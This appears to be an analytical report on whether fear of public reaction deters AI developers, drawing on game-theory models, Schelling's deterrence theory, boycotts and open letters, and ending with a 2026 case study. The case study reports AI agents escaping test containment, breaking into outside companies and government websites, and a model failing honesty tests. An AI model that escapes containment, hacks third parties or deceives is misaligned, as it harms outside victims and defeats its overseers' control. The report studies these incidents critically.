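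Publicity is also a poor guide to how serious a problem is. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published a blog post claiming that fraud using deepfakes had become "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale, but the "study" was only an informal post. Developers have less reason to fear scrutiny if they think it depends on which stories happen to spread.

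Even a reaction to a real problem may not last. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in most American domestic problems follows a cycle that depends more on the public's boredom than on changes in the problem. People ignore a problem, then become alarmed about it and enthusiastic about solving it. They then realise what a solution would cost, gradually lose interest and move on. Critics have objected that the cycle has too many stages and that new institutions can sustain attention.

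*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea against the record of government activity. Agencies created and reorganised the most offices when public concern was at its peak or just afterwards. If governments respond to AI in the same way, an incident that becomes public during a wave of alarm is much more likely to lead to a new regulator than the same incident a year later. Suppose the public is 50% likely to react during the alarm and 10% likely afterwards. Waiting saves the developer in the example $150 million if it expects the alarm to last, and $30 million if it expects the alarm to fade before an incident.

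Users may also dislike a company and keep paying it. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), a paper on public consultations about AI, cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries in which only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Yet AI use and developers' revenue have both grown enormously since then. Someone who distrusts a company but finds its chatbot useful at work has to give up a useful tool to punish the company.

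The public has trouble making its threats believable. Before a release, customers want the developer to believe they will leave if it is careless. But after an incident, the harm is already done, and a customer who leaves bears all the trouble and expense of switching while getting almost none of the benefit of making developers more careful in future. Most customers will therefore stay, and a developer that understands this can ignore their threat.

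The police can make credible threats because it is their job to carry them out. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, officers called gang members to meetings and told them that if any member committed serious violence, the whole gang would face every available legal penalty. Other American cities copied the approach. A version in High Point, North Carolina, at first seemed to have very large effects, but later assessments found much smaller ones. Courts and regulators can likewise commit themselves to punishing AI developers in a way that customers and newspaper readers can't.

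### Who pays to find out

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models the decision to investigate a developer as part of a game with four kinds of player. Commentators, such as journalists, recommend AI products to users. They can pay to investigate a developer, in which case they always get the answer right, or guess without investigating. Commentators therefore choose whether to be accurate, whereas an outlet's accuracy is fixed in the media model described earlier.

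Suppose a commentator gains 5 in reputation for a right recommendation, loses 1 for a wrong one, and guesses wrong half the time. Before subtracting its cost, investigating is then worth 0.5 × (5 + 1), or 3, more than guessing. Balabanova and colleagues tried investigation costs of 0.5 and 5. The commentator would investigate at the lower cost but not at the higher one, where investigating is worthwhile only if the gain from being right and the loss from being wrong add up to more than 10.

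Whether developers choose to make their products safe depends on whether commentators investigate or guess. With the researchers' standard numbers, a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its product and spends 0.5 to make the product safe. If every commentator investigates and users follow the recommendations, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing. If every commentator guesses, a safe developer earns 1.5 on average and an unsafe one earns 2, assuming no regulator steps in.

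With these payoffs, a developer earns more by being safe once more than one commentator in eight investigates, so a few diligent reporters could be enough. But this assumes that users completely abandon an unsafe product when a reporter exposes it, and real customers don't. If an exposed developer lost only a tenth of its users, it would still earn 3.6, compared with 3.5 for a safe developer, so being unsafe would be more profitable even if every commentator investigated.

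The game also points to a way press scrutiny could backfire. When commentators reliably expose unsafe developers, regulators have little left to catch, so they stop enforcing. If the commentators then lost interest, as Downs's cycle suggests they might, neither they nor the regulators would be monitoring developers.

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles. The simulated commentators investigated when the reward for being right was high enough, and the simulated users always adopted the product, since even an unsafe one was slightly better than nothing. Neither the equations nor the simulations use data on real newspapers or companies. Still, some AI models plausibly take much more effort to investigate than others. A reporter can test a public chatbot in an afternoon, but finding out how a company uses an unreleased model usually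 requires a source inside the company.

### A reaction that ends in a weak rule

Public anger sometimes produces a law, and a law that is always enforced is about as credible as a reaction can be. It can still fail if its requirements are weak. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a company that builds a general AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can spend money on safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

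In their simplest example, with revenue split equally, the first company raises the product's safety to 0.25 and the second raises it to 0.50. If the government requires a level of 0.49 from the second company only, the first spends nothing on safety, knowing that the second must reach 0.49 anyway to stay in business. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the first company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25, and the second company's profit falls almost to zero.

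The fall can be larger. With the same numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the legal minimum, so a rule set at 0.38 would make the product about a quarter less safe than no rule. A requirement below 0.375 changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of the game, for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule backfires.

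They also found that if the law requires 0.5 from the first company and 1 from the second, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each would have invested more if it could have trusted the other to do its share, and the law gives each that assurance. This might be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

The mechanism differs from deterrence because the first company is leaving the work to someone else, not avoiding punishment. But the model is a useful warning about how public anger could backfire. A government under pressure to act could regulate the hospital or travel agency that uses a chatbot, which is easier than regulating the company that built it, and the builder would then have less reason to test the chatbot before release.

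Companies can also act voluntarily to make a law less likely. Suppose a developer expects a 40% chance of a strict law that would cost it $5 billion, and a voluntary safety programme costing $300 million would cut that chance to 20%. The programme would reduce the expected cost of the law by $1 billion, which is more than the programme costs. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett analysed this strategy in 2000 using releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They found that companies reduced their releases more where conservation groups had more members, and they took higher membership as a sign that regulation was more likely.

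That is some of the better evidence that the prospect of a political reaction alone changes what companies do. But the outcome for the public depends on what they offer. If a press release and an advisory board are enough to calm legislators, companies will offer those and keep releasing models as before.

### Voters and data centres

By late 2026 Americans were paying attention to AI. Many people had data centres on their minds when they voted in November, and Congress and several state legislatures were working on rules to restrain AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*. The article lists fears of a financial bubble, environmental damage and a technological cold war. The 2023 survey had found people worried about jobs, human autonomy, democracy and human rights. Few of these worries are about whether a company tested a particular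 model for long enough.

Anger at data centres gives a developer very little reason to delay a release. People who live near a data centre object to its noise, its use of water and electricity, or its effect on their bills, and they would object just as much if the models running inside it were safe. If a state's block on new data centres cost a developer $5 billion, it would lose that money whether it tested its next model for ten more weeks or released it at once. The loss therefore doesn't affect that choice, just as losses from a rival's scandal don't. The developer may not even bear the loss directly, since AI companies often rent their computers.

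A data centre usually needs permission from local officials, who answer to the people living nearby and can refuse before construction starts. In most cases, a company needs no such permission to release a model. The same level of public anger is therefore a much more credible threat to a data centre than to a model release.

The elections could still affect releases indirectly. Politicians who won votes by opposing data centres may be quicker to punish a developer after an incident, and their voters may already be suspicious of the company. If this raised the chance of a reaction from 30% to 40%, waiting would save the developer in the example $120 million instead of $90 million, which is still too little to make it wait. Politicians might instead restrict data centres, tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and leave releases alone.

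Few people have replied when governments have asked the public about AI. Aaronson and Moreno compared consultations in three countries, where the United States received 326 comments, Australia 510 and Colombia 73. They found little sign in any of the three that officials had responded to what people wrote. They blame governments for doing little to publicise the consultations or to prepare people to take part.

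The 2024 American consultation bears directly on release decisions because it was about whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models. Individuals sent about three-quarters of the comments, and the 81 who chose to remain anonymous strongly favoured open-source AI. People who write to a government agency about model weights are hardly typical voters, but their answers show that a developer can face pressure to release more as well as less.

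Executives don't seem to have concluded from the elections that they must stop. In the weeks after the vote, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also wanted it to slow down enough to be safe. Meta was planning to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, mostly because it expected demand for its AI products to soar. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts that customers were adopting its AI products ever faster. Executives have an obvious interest in sounding confident, but if voters' anger had made them expect a damaging reaction to their next release, one might have expected at least some of them to tell investors.

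## Demands made in advance and reactions to completed events

Opponents of a data centre make their demands before it is built. People have also made advance demands of AI developers, asking them to halt training, not to build a whole class of AI, or to drop a single product. These demands put pressure on developers in a different way than anger after an incident does.

### Deterring and compelling

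In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on war, *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from "compellence", the use of a threat to make an opponent act or stop what it is already doing.

A country can deter an enemy by laying a minefield and waiting, and nothing happens unless the enemy walks into it. To compel an enemy, the country usually has to take action, such as a blockade, and continue it until the enemy gives way.

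Schelling thought compelling an opponent was harder than deterring one. A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because if it works nobody has to carry it out. Compelling often means hurting the opponent until it complies, so the side applying the pressure has to be able to tolerate its own action for as long as that takes. "There has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes," he wrote, though a deadline that is too short makes compliance impossible.

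A demand that an opponent go back is less clear than a demand that it stay where it is, because the opponent has to know how far to go. It also has to believe that giving way will end the matter. A country that has held its fire for years has shown that it won't shoot while nobody crosses the line, but it is much harder to show in advance that it won't demand a further retreat after the first.

Giving in to a compellent threat is also easy for others to see. The Soviet Union never had to admit that NATO had deterred it from invading Western Europe, and perhaps it never meant to invade. But when it removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962, under an American naval blockade, it couldn't claim that it had been about to do so anyway. A government that cares about its standing may therefore refuse to do something it would have done willingly if no one had demanded it.

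An AI developer's fear of the public anger that would follow an incident works as deterrence. The public does nothing unless an incident happens, it sets no deadline, and a developer that takes more care doesn't have to say why. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell when deterrence has worked.

A call to halt a training programme is compellence, because the developer has already hired the staff and rented the computers. Schelling pointed out that making an opponent stop something raises the same timing problem as making it act. The developer will want to know the deadline for stopping, which computing jobs count as training, and what would allow it to start again.

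A call not to launch a particular product falls between deterring a release and forcing a withdrawal. The developer doesn't have to withdraw anything from sale, but if it has already announced the product, shelving it looks like giving in. An objection raised while the product is still an idea works more like deterrence, and the public may never hear of the product or the objection.

### What an advance threat is worth

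On these figures, advance demands are a more promising deterrent than anger after incidents, provided that somebody can back them up. For the developer in the earlier example, waiting costs $110 million more than it saves. For anger after incidents alone to close that gap, the public's reaction would have to cost the developer about $11 billion instead of $5 billion.

A boycott that starts if the developer refuses to wait doesn't depend on an incident. If the developer thinks such a boycott is 30% likely, one costing about $370 million would affect its decision as much as an extra $6 billion in losses from public anger after an incident.

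An advance demand can also address dangers that later anger can't, such as a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer and leaves it with nothing more to lose to an angry public. The harder part is finding people able and willing to impose the $370 million.

### Why people react more easily after the event

The table compares anger after an incident with two kinds of advance demand on five points that affect whether people can put pressure on a developer.

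| | Anger after an incident | Call not to launch a product | Call to halt a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sure are people that the harm is real? | It has happened, though people may dispute its scale | It is a prediction, sometimes based on similar products | It is a prediction on which experts disagree |
| Can anyone name the victims? | Usually | They can name a group, such as children | Everyone, so nobody in particular |
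| Is it clear whom to blame? | Yes, if outsiders can trace the incident | Yes, one company | No, the whole industry is involved |
| Who can carry out a threat? | Courts, regulators and, to some extent, customers | Staff, advisers and customers | Mostly governments |
| Can outsiders check compliance? | They see only whether incidents happen | Easily, since the product is on sale or it isn't | Hardly, without inspectors in the data centres |

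The first three points matter largely because they determine who will act on the fourth. A named victim can hire a lawyer, and a judge needs a harm and a defendant. A prediction gives nobody grounds to sue, and a developer that rejects it can usually quote a respected scientist who agrees with the developer. When the demand covers the whole industry, each company can reply that it will stop when the others do.

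Compliance is the exception. A narrow advance demand does better here than anger after an incident, because outsiders can check whether a company has kept a product off the market far more easily than whether it has been careful.

Completed events can also change what governments pay attention to. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents as "focusing events", sudden and harmful events that draw the attention of the public and officials at about the same time. Most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, which often tried to expand or contain the issue.

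The same contest could follow an AI incident. Campaigners would present a break-in by an AI agent as evidence about all advanced AI, while the developer would call it a fault in one test. An incident can therefore revive a demand that officials had ignored, but only if the groups behind that demand win the argument over the incident's meaning before attention fades.

### Boycotts and private pressure

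Campaigners who can't get a law passed often pressure the company directly. Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, defined this type of conflict as one that doesn't rely on lawmaking or the courts. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, modelled a campaign as an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward for meeting it, and a harm for refusing. A company that cares only about profit complies if the reward and the harm together are worth at least as much as the profit it would lose by complying. For example, if complying would reduce profit by $110 million, praise worth $40 million and a guaranteed loss of $70 million for refusing would be just enough.

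Some companies in the model refuse on principle, so campaigners ask for more from a company they think will listen. If all the costs and values in the model's worked example equal 1, campaigners who think a company is 50% likely to be responsive demand a change of 1 unit and threaten a harm of 0.5. If they think it is 80% likely, they demand 2.5 units and threaten a harm of 2, because they will probably not have to carry out the threat. That would fit the protest outside Anthropic, which has made safety part of its brand, although its stock-market debut that day was also a good reason to protest there.

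A company can also change its practices before anyone asks. In the worked example, it has to make less than half the change that campaigners would have demanded, because an early change saves them the expense of a campaign. But the company has reason to do this only if it trusts them not to come back for more, because otherwise it gains nothing by moving first. This problem, Schelling's second mile, is a real one for AI, since a developer that paused for six months would have no assurance that the same people wouldn't ask for another six.

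Baron and Diermeier's main example is the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), which wanted companies to stop logging old forests. Timber companies sell little directly to the public, so RAN pressured the shops that sold their wood. Home Depot agreed to phase out wood from old forests, and its competitor Lowe's agreed before RAN had run any advertisements. Boise Cascade, a timber company that faced losing those buyers, then agreed to stop logging old forests.

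RAN's threats were credible because it had a record of persisting. It expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. It campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, although it was clear early on that they were unlikely to change much. AI companies replace their models within months, so an ordinary RAN campaign would outlast several generations of models.

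The RAN campaigns are success stories, but Brayden King, a professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, has studied a broader sample. According to the school, he looked at 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005, and about a quarter won a concession. All 133 boycotts had attracted the attention of five national newspapers, so the rate for boycotts in general is presumably lower. A later study of 210 boycotts found a rate of about 22%, according to Kellogg Insight.

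Boycotts usually work by threatening a company's reputation, which affects its share price, and seldom by reducing sales. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, argued that the threat reaches companies indirectly, through the media. He found that boycotts were most successful when they drew heavy coverage, especially against companies with declining sales and earlier damage to their reputations. In King's data, a company's shares fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each day of sustained national coverage.

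Customers who complain about an AI company but keep paying it may therefore still have some influence. By King's measures, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were poor targets in 2026 because their sales were growing quickly. According to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, King has also suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out" because so many boycotts are under way.

### Two calls to stop building

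In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter. The signers, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. The demand was fairly well designed as compellence because it specified what the laboratories should do and for how long, but the signers had no way to punish a refusal.

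No leading developer announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, which it later presented as stronger than GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so in one respect OpenAI was doing what the signers wanted. But he criticised the letter, and a company that has just finished one large model often needs months before it starts training the next. If the letter did influence him, he had a reason not to say so, as Schelling explains.

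The choice of signers may have weakened the demand. A columnist whose piece Techyes reposted supported a brief pause but applied "a pretty steep discount" to anything Musk said. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, which would not have reassured people who suspected that he wanted time to catch up. The columnist also took seriously the journalist Ezra Klein's objection that the companies' business models deserved more attention than their speed.

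In October 2025 the same institute organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, a bipartisan group of more than 50,000 people signed the call.

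The demand to prohibit superintelligence had more supporters than the 2023 letter but was harder to enforce. It set no date, and the prohibition would end when certain results were achieved, a type of condition that Schelling thought made compliance hard to judge. Because nobody had yet built superintelligence, a company could claim to be complying while it trained its next model. Leading companies continued to train more capable models in 2026.

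The petition's signers may have been aiming at governments rather than developers, since only governments can prohibit anything. Egorov and Harstad model a similar strategy in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*. When a regulator exists, activists boycott a company to make regulation more likely, and the company improves its conduct to prevent it. A petition could likewise succeed without any developer agreeing to it, though signing takes much less effort than boycotting, so signatures are weaker evidence for legislators of how strongly people feel.

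### A letter to Washington

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies, employees of the leading developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The first 1,134 signers included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

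Frontier lab employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These are ways to slow the most advanced AI work once AI systems do much of it themselves. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi emphasised that the signers wanted these tools ready for later and were not calling for a slowdown now.

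OpenAI and Anthropic gave up very little by endorsing the letter, because its signers asked nothing of either company, set no deadline and made no threat. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signers might have had recent government restrictions on AI models in mind. Schelling thought vague demands had one advantage, that a government can meet them without appearing to submit. However, nobody can say when the government has failed to meet them.

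The companies had a reason to want the US government involved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a puzzle in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each is tempted not to. A government could remove the temptation by slowing every developer at once.

Baron and Diermeier describe a bank in a similar position. After Citigroup accepted RAN's demands about its lending, the bank's chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase and urge them to do the same. The AI companies, however, supported rules for everyone without first giving anything up.

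OpenAI did pause some of its own training that summer, but Altman said the security breach had forced it to and did not credit the letter. The breach may well have increased the number of signatures, as Birkland's work would suggest, but the signers' main worry was competition to automate AI research, which predated the breach.

Governments can enforce an advance demand when they want to. Fortune reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials had decided that its abilities resembled those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The officials acted before the model had harmed anyone. Unlike the signers of the open letters, they were dealing with one company and one model, and OpenAI had reason to think they would follow through.

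### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let adults have sexually explicit text conversations with ChatGPT, and Altman supported it. Members of the company's advisory council on AI and well-being, which includes experts in psychology and neuroscience, warned that the feature could lead to compulsive use and emotional dependence, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. OpenAI delayed the feature, and in March 2026 put it off "indefinitely", according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Vice's *OpenAI Is Pulling Back on Its Erotic Chatbot. Here’s Why*.

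This demand was easier to press than most demands made in advance. The harm was still a prediction, but people had already formed unhealthy attachments to ordinary chatbots. Critics could name minors as likely victims, and only OpenAI would be to blame. Anyone with a ChatGPT account would know whether the company had launched the feature, and customers would lose nothing they already used if it held the feature back.

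Neither article reports that any of the advisers threatened to resign or go public, and they may not have needed to. If OpenAI had launched the feature and a teenager had come to harm, the advisers' warnings would have made the news coverage and any lawsuit much worse for the company. An insider's objection can therefore strengthen deterrence even if nobody makes a threat. In the earlier example, the developer would wait if such an objection raised the chance of a reaction from 30% to 70%, because waiting would then save $210 million.

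There are other explanations. OpenAI's system for detecting users' ages had an error rate of about 12% in internal tests. If it mistook minors for adults that often, the problem might have stopped the launch even if the advisers had been enthusiastic. OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, around the same time, ending a recent deal with Disney. Managers may have been cutting back on products outside the main business.

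The word "indefinitely" is slight evidence against the technical explanation, because a company usually postpones a product with a fixable fault only until the fault is fixed. The word fits an objection to the whole idea better, but it also fits a loss of interest. Vice reported months of internal conflict as well as outside pressure, so the advisers probably had some effect, though it's impossible to say how much.

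### Do narrow demands from insiders do better?

Schelling warned against treating a government as one person. A threat may work by strengthening people in the government who already want to comply, and the same should be true of a company. Altman backed adult mode while others at OpenAI opposed it, and outside critics gave the opponents another argument. The company also risked much less by dropping one feature than it would have by halting the training of its main models.

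Research on other industries suggests that insiders have some influence. King (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, cites a 2008 study by Briscoe and Safford as evidence that employee activism started the spread of workplace benefits for same-sex partners. Outside pressure can also lead companies to create internal bodies. Between 1993 and 2009, a period of frequent protests and boycotts, the share of companies with a committee on social responsibility rose from about 13% to 28%, according to Kellogg Insight. A committee is an easy concession, but members of OpenAI's advisory council, a similar body, later objected to a product that the chief executive wanted.

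Being an insider with a narrow demand is not always enough. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The letter urged the companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it could use their AI. Asking a company to keep existing limits should be easier than asking for a change. But the Pentagon was a customer able to carry out a threat, and it had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to allow certain uses. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

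Four cases (the two petitions, *Pacing the Frontier* and adult mode) are too few to show that narrow demands work better. Adult mode is the only one in which a company clearly retreated, and it differs from the others in almost every way. The demand was narrow, involved insiders and concerned a single company, which had little to lose by giving in.

The pattern could also be chance. King found that well-publicised boycotts had a one-in-four chance of winning a concession. If each of the four advance demands had the same chance, there would be a 68% chance that at least one would succeed. If only one succeeded, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the narrowest.

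People publish open letters to be noticed, so everyone can see when one fails, but advisers' objections usually become known only if someone tells a reporter. Nobody can count the products that companies launched despite objections that never leaked, or those they quietly dropped on their advisers' advice.

OpenAI's later decision on adult mode could still provide a better test. If it launches the feature once its age detection is reliable, the 12% error rate was probably the main obstacle. If the detection improves and OpenAI still doesn't launch the feature while competitors make money from similar products, the advisers' objections will look more important.

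## The agent incidents of 2026 and the pauses that followed

OpenAI risked little by dropping adult mode, but it risked more in 2026 when it twice stopped training its most capable models after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped the closed systems meant to hold them. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models that year. Anthropic then delayed some of its work, while Google kept releasing models.

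The period from July to December 2026 is the best available test of whether developers act on an expected public reaction. Four companies had similar incidents, and the public learned of them on known dates. The test is still rough because the companies watched each other throughout, so their choices weren't independent, and because most of what outsiders know about their motives comes from the companies themselves.

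### What happened and when

KTVU lists the dates on which most of these events became public. The table adds what each developer did and the reason it gave.

| Became public | Incident | Outside reaction | What the developer did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test | A US senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September | Paused much of its model development for two weeks in August | The attack, and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking |
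| 30 July | Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | Press coverage | Paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | To improve security and alignment |
| 5 August | Meta's Muse model broke into a company during a test by an outside security firm | Press coverage | Later delayed a Muse model | A mistake in setting up the test; for the delay, safety and security concerns |
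| 18 September | Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, during a test | The *Wall Street Journal* asked about it before Google disclosed it | Carried on releasing models | None, since it announced no pause |
| Late September | An OpenAI model in training got out of its closed network | Press coverage | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models until 1 October | To strengthen containment |
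| 28 September | No break-in: GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in OpenAI's own tests | Press coverage | Called off the October release | The model did not stay reliably within what users had authorised |
| 30 November | None | Anthropic's shares rose, and critics said its proposals favoured large firms | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

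The Hugging Face attack prompted the August pause, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, as worries around AI capabilities grow*. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Anthropic described its pause in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned the Muse delay but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

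The table probably omits many incidents. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that Anthropic had also disclosed unintended actions by Claude on outside systems, including some US government websites.

### Training resumed, but GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out

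Accounts of the September pause disagree about when the escape behind it happened. NDTV and IANS both give 2 September, but OpenAI's own statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. The later date is much more likely because OpenAI announced the pause in the last week of that month. The earlier date may be a typo.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after a pause of at most eleven days, but did not announce the restart until 23 October. In mid-November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the restart as recent, which makes the pause sound longer than it was.

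OpenAI changed how it trains its models after the pause. They now learn to browse on a saved copy of the web, with no connection to the real one. The company also had its own agents attack its research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service it had left connected for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. These changes presumably cost more than the eleven days of idle computers, and they have lasted longer than the pause.

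GPT-6.1 Astra appears never to have gone on sale, even in restricted form. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed GPT-6.1 as a model the company had held back.

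OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October. It called off that release, and the replacement, GPT-6.2, came out between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have, depending on the planned day. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout. Although GPT-6.1 was finished, cancelling it meant only that OpenAI sold a slightly older model for a few more weeks.

Reports of Anthropic's November announcement differ on what the company delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the relevant paragraph, in which the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from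 November to January.

Anthropic took two other steps that had no fixed length. It stopped the general release of some new models until it had better filters for detecting misuse, and it limited its own employees' use of one model while testing continued. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that neither step prevented Anthropic from releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

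### What politicians did

The political reaction has been broad but mild so far. On 3 September two American lawmakers introduced the first bill to pause AI development, which Semafor called largely symbolic. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack that month, according to Axios. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which would mean the attack didn't cause it.

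The day before that confirmation, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The White House also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. After Anthropic's disclosure about government websites, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems.

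Hawley's inquiry was the only one of these measures that targeted a single company over its own incident. The others applied to the whole industry, so a developer would have faced them however careful it had been. An inquiry takes up lawyers' time and can turn up embarrassing documents, but none of the measures is itself a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

The November elections made a harsher response more likely. Johnson writes that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority for a new Democratic majority. A developer planning for 2027 therefore had more reason to expect a law than it had in July.

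### Six explanations and what they predict

Fear of a public reaction is only one possible reason for the pauses. The developers may have been worried about the break-ins themselves or following their own written rules. Their researchers may have insisted on pausing. The developers may also have feared lawsuits or wanted to avoid a scandal before selling shares. Each explanation predicts something slightly different.

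| Explanation | When a developer should stop | Which developers should stop | What they should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected public reaction | When another incident would look worst | Those the public is watching most closely | Whatever could cause the next headline |
| Direct security risk | As soon as a model gets out | Those whose containment failed | Training and testing, until they repair the fault |
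| Own thresholds | When a test result crosses a written limit | Those that have written such limits | Whatever the policy names |
| Staff pressure | After objections or resignations | Those that fear losing researchers | Whatever the staff object to |
| Liability | Once they know of a fault, because repeating it looks negligent | Those that have harmed outsiders | The activity that did the harm |
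| Approaching share sale | Before the sale | Those about to sell shares | Risky work, but not current products |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July and announced its first pause on 18 August. Some work may have stopped before the announcement, but the four-week gap suggests that the attack alone was not enough to prompt the pause. The evidence about Astra changed during those weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause: the attack and preliminary signs that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability.

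That level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it revised in 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A model at that level requires stronger safeguards. The August pause therefore fits fairly well with the explanation based on the company's own thresholds.

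OpenAI still released Astra to its first customers two days after confirming the model's Critical rating. By November, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both of OpenAI's new models had reached that level, and ordinary ChatGPT subscribers could use them, with more monitoring and tighter filters. In practice, a Critical rating determines which safeguards OpenAI must add, and the company itself decides when they are sufficient.

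OpenAI's September pause came after a model in training had reached an outside chatbot. This was much less serious than breaking into another company, yet this time OpenAI stopped within days and stopped more. Fear of losing customers can't have been the reason, because OpenAI's revenue had grown through the summer, giving it less cause for that fear than in July.

Direct security risk explains the faster response better. OpenAI learned in July that its containment had a hole, and in September that it still had one after being strengthened. The second discovery was more worrying, even if the escape did less harm. Liability also predicts a faster response, because a court that might forgive one unforeseen failure would be less forgiving of a second. So does the political reaction, since OpenAI now had a Senate inquiry to answer.

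Within about a week, OpenAI then announced the pause, called off GPT-6.1, published guidelines on safety evidence and signed the accord. The guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argue that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run of a certain type. Because these events were so close together, their dates can't show which pressure led to which decision.

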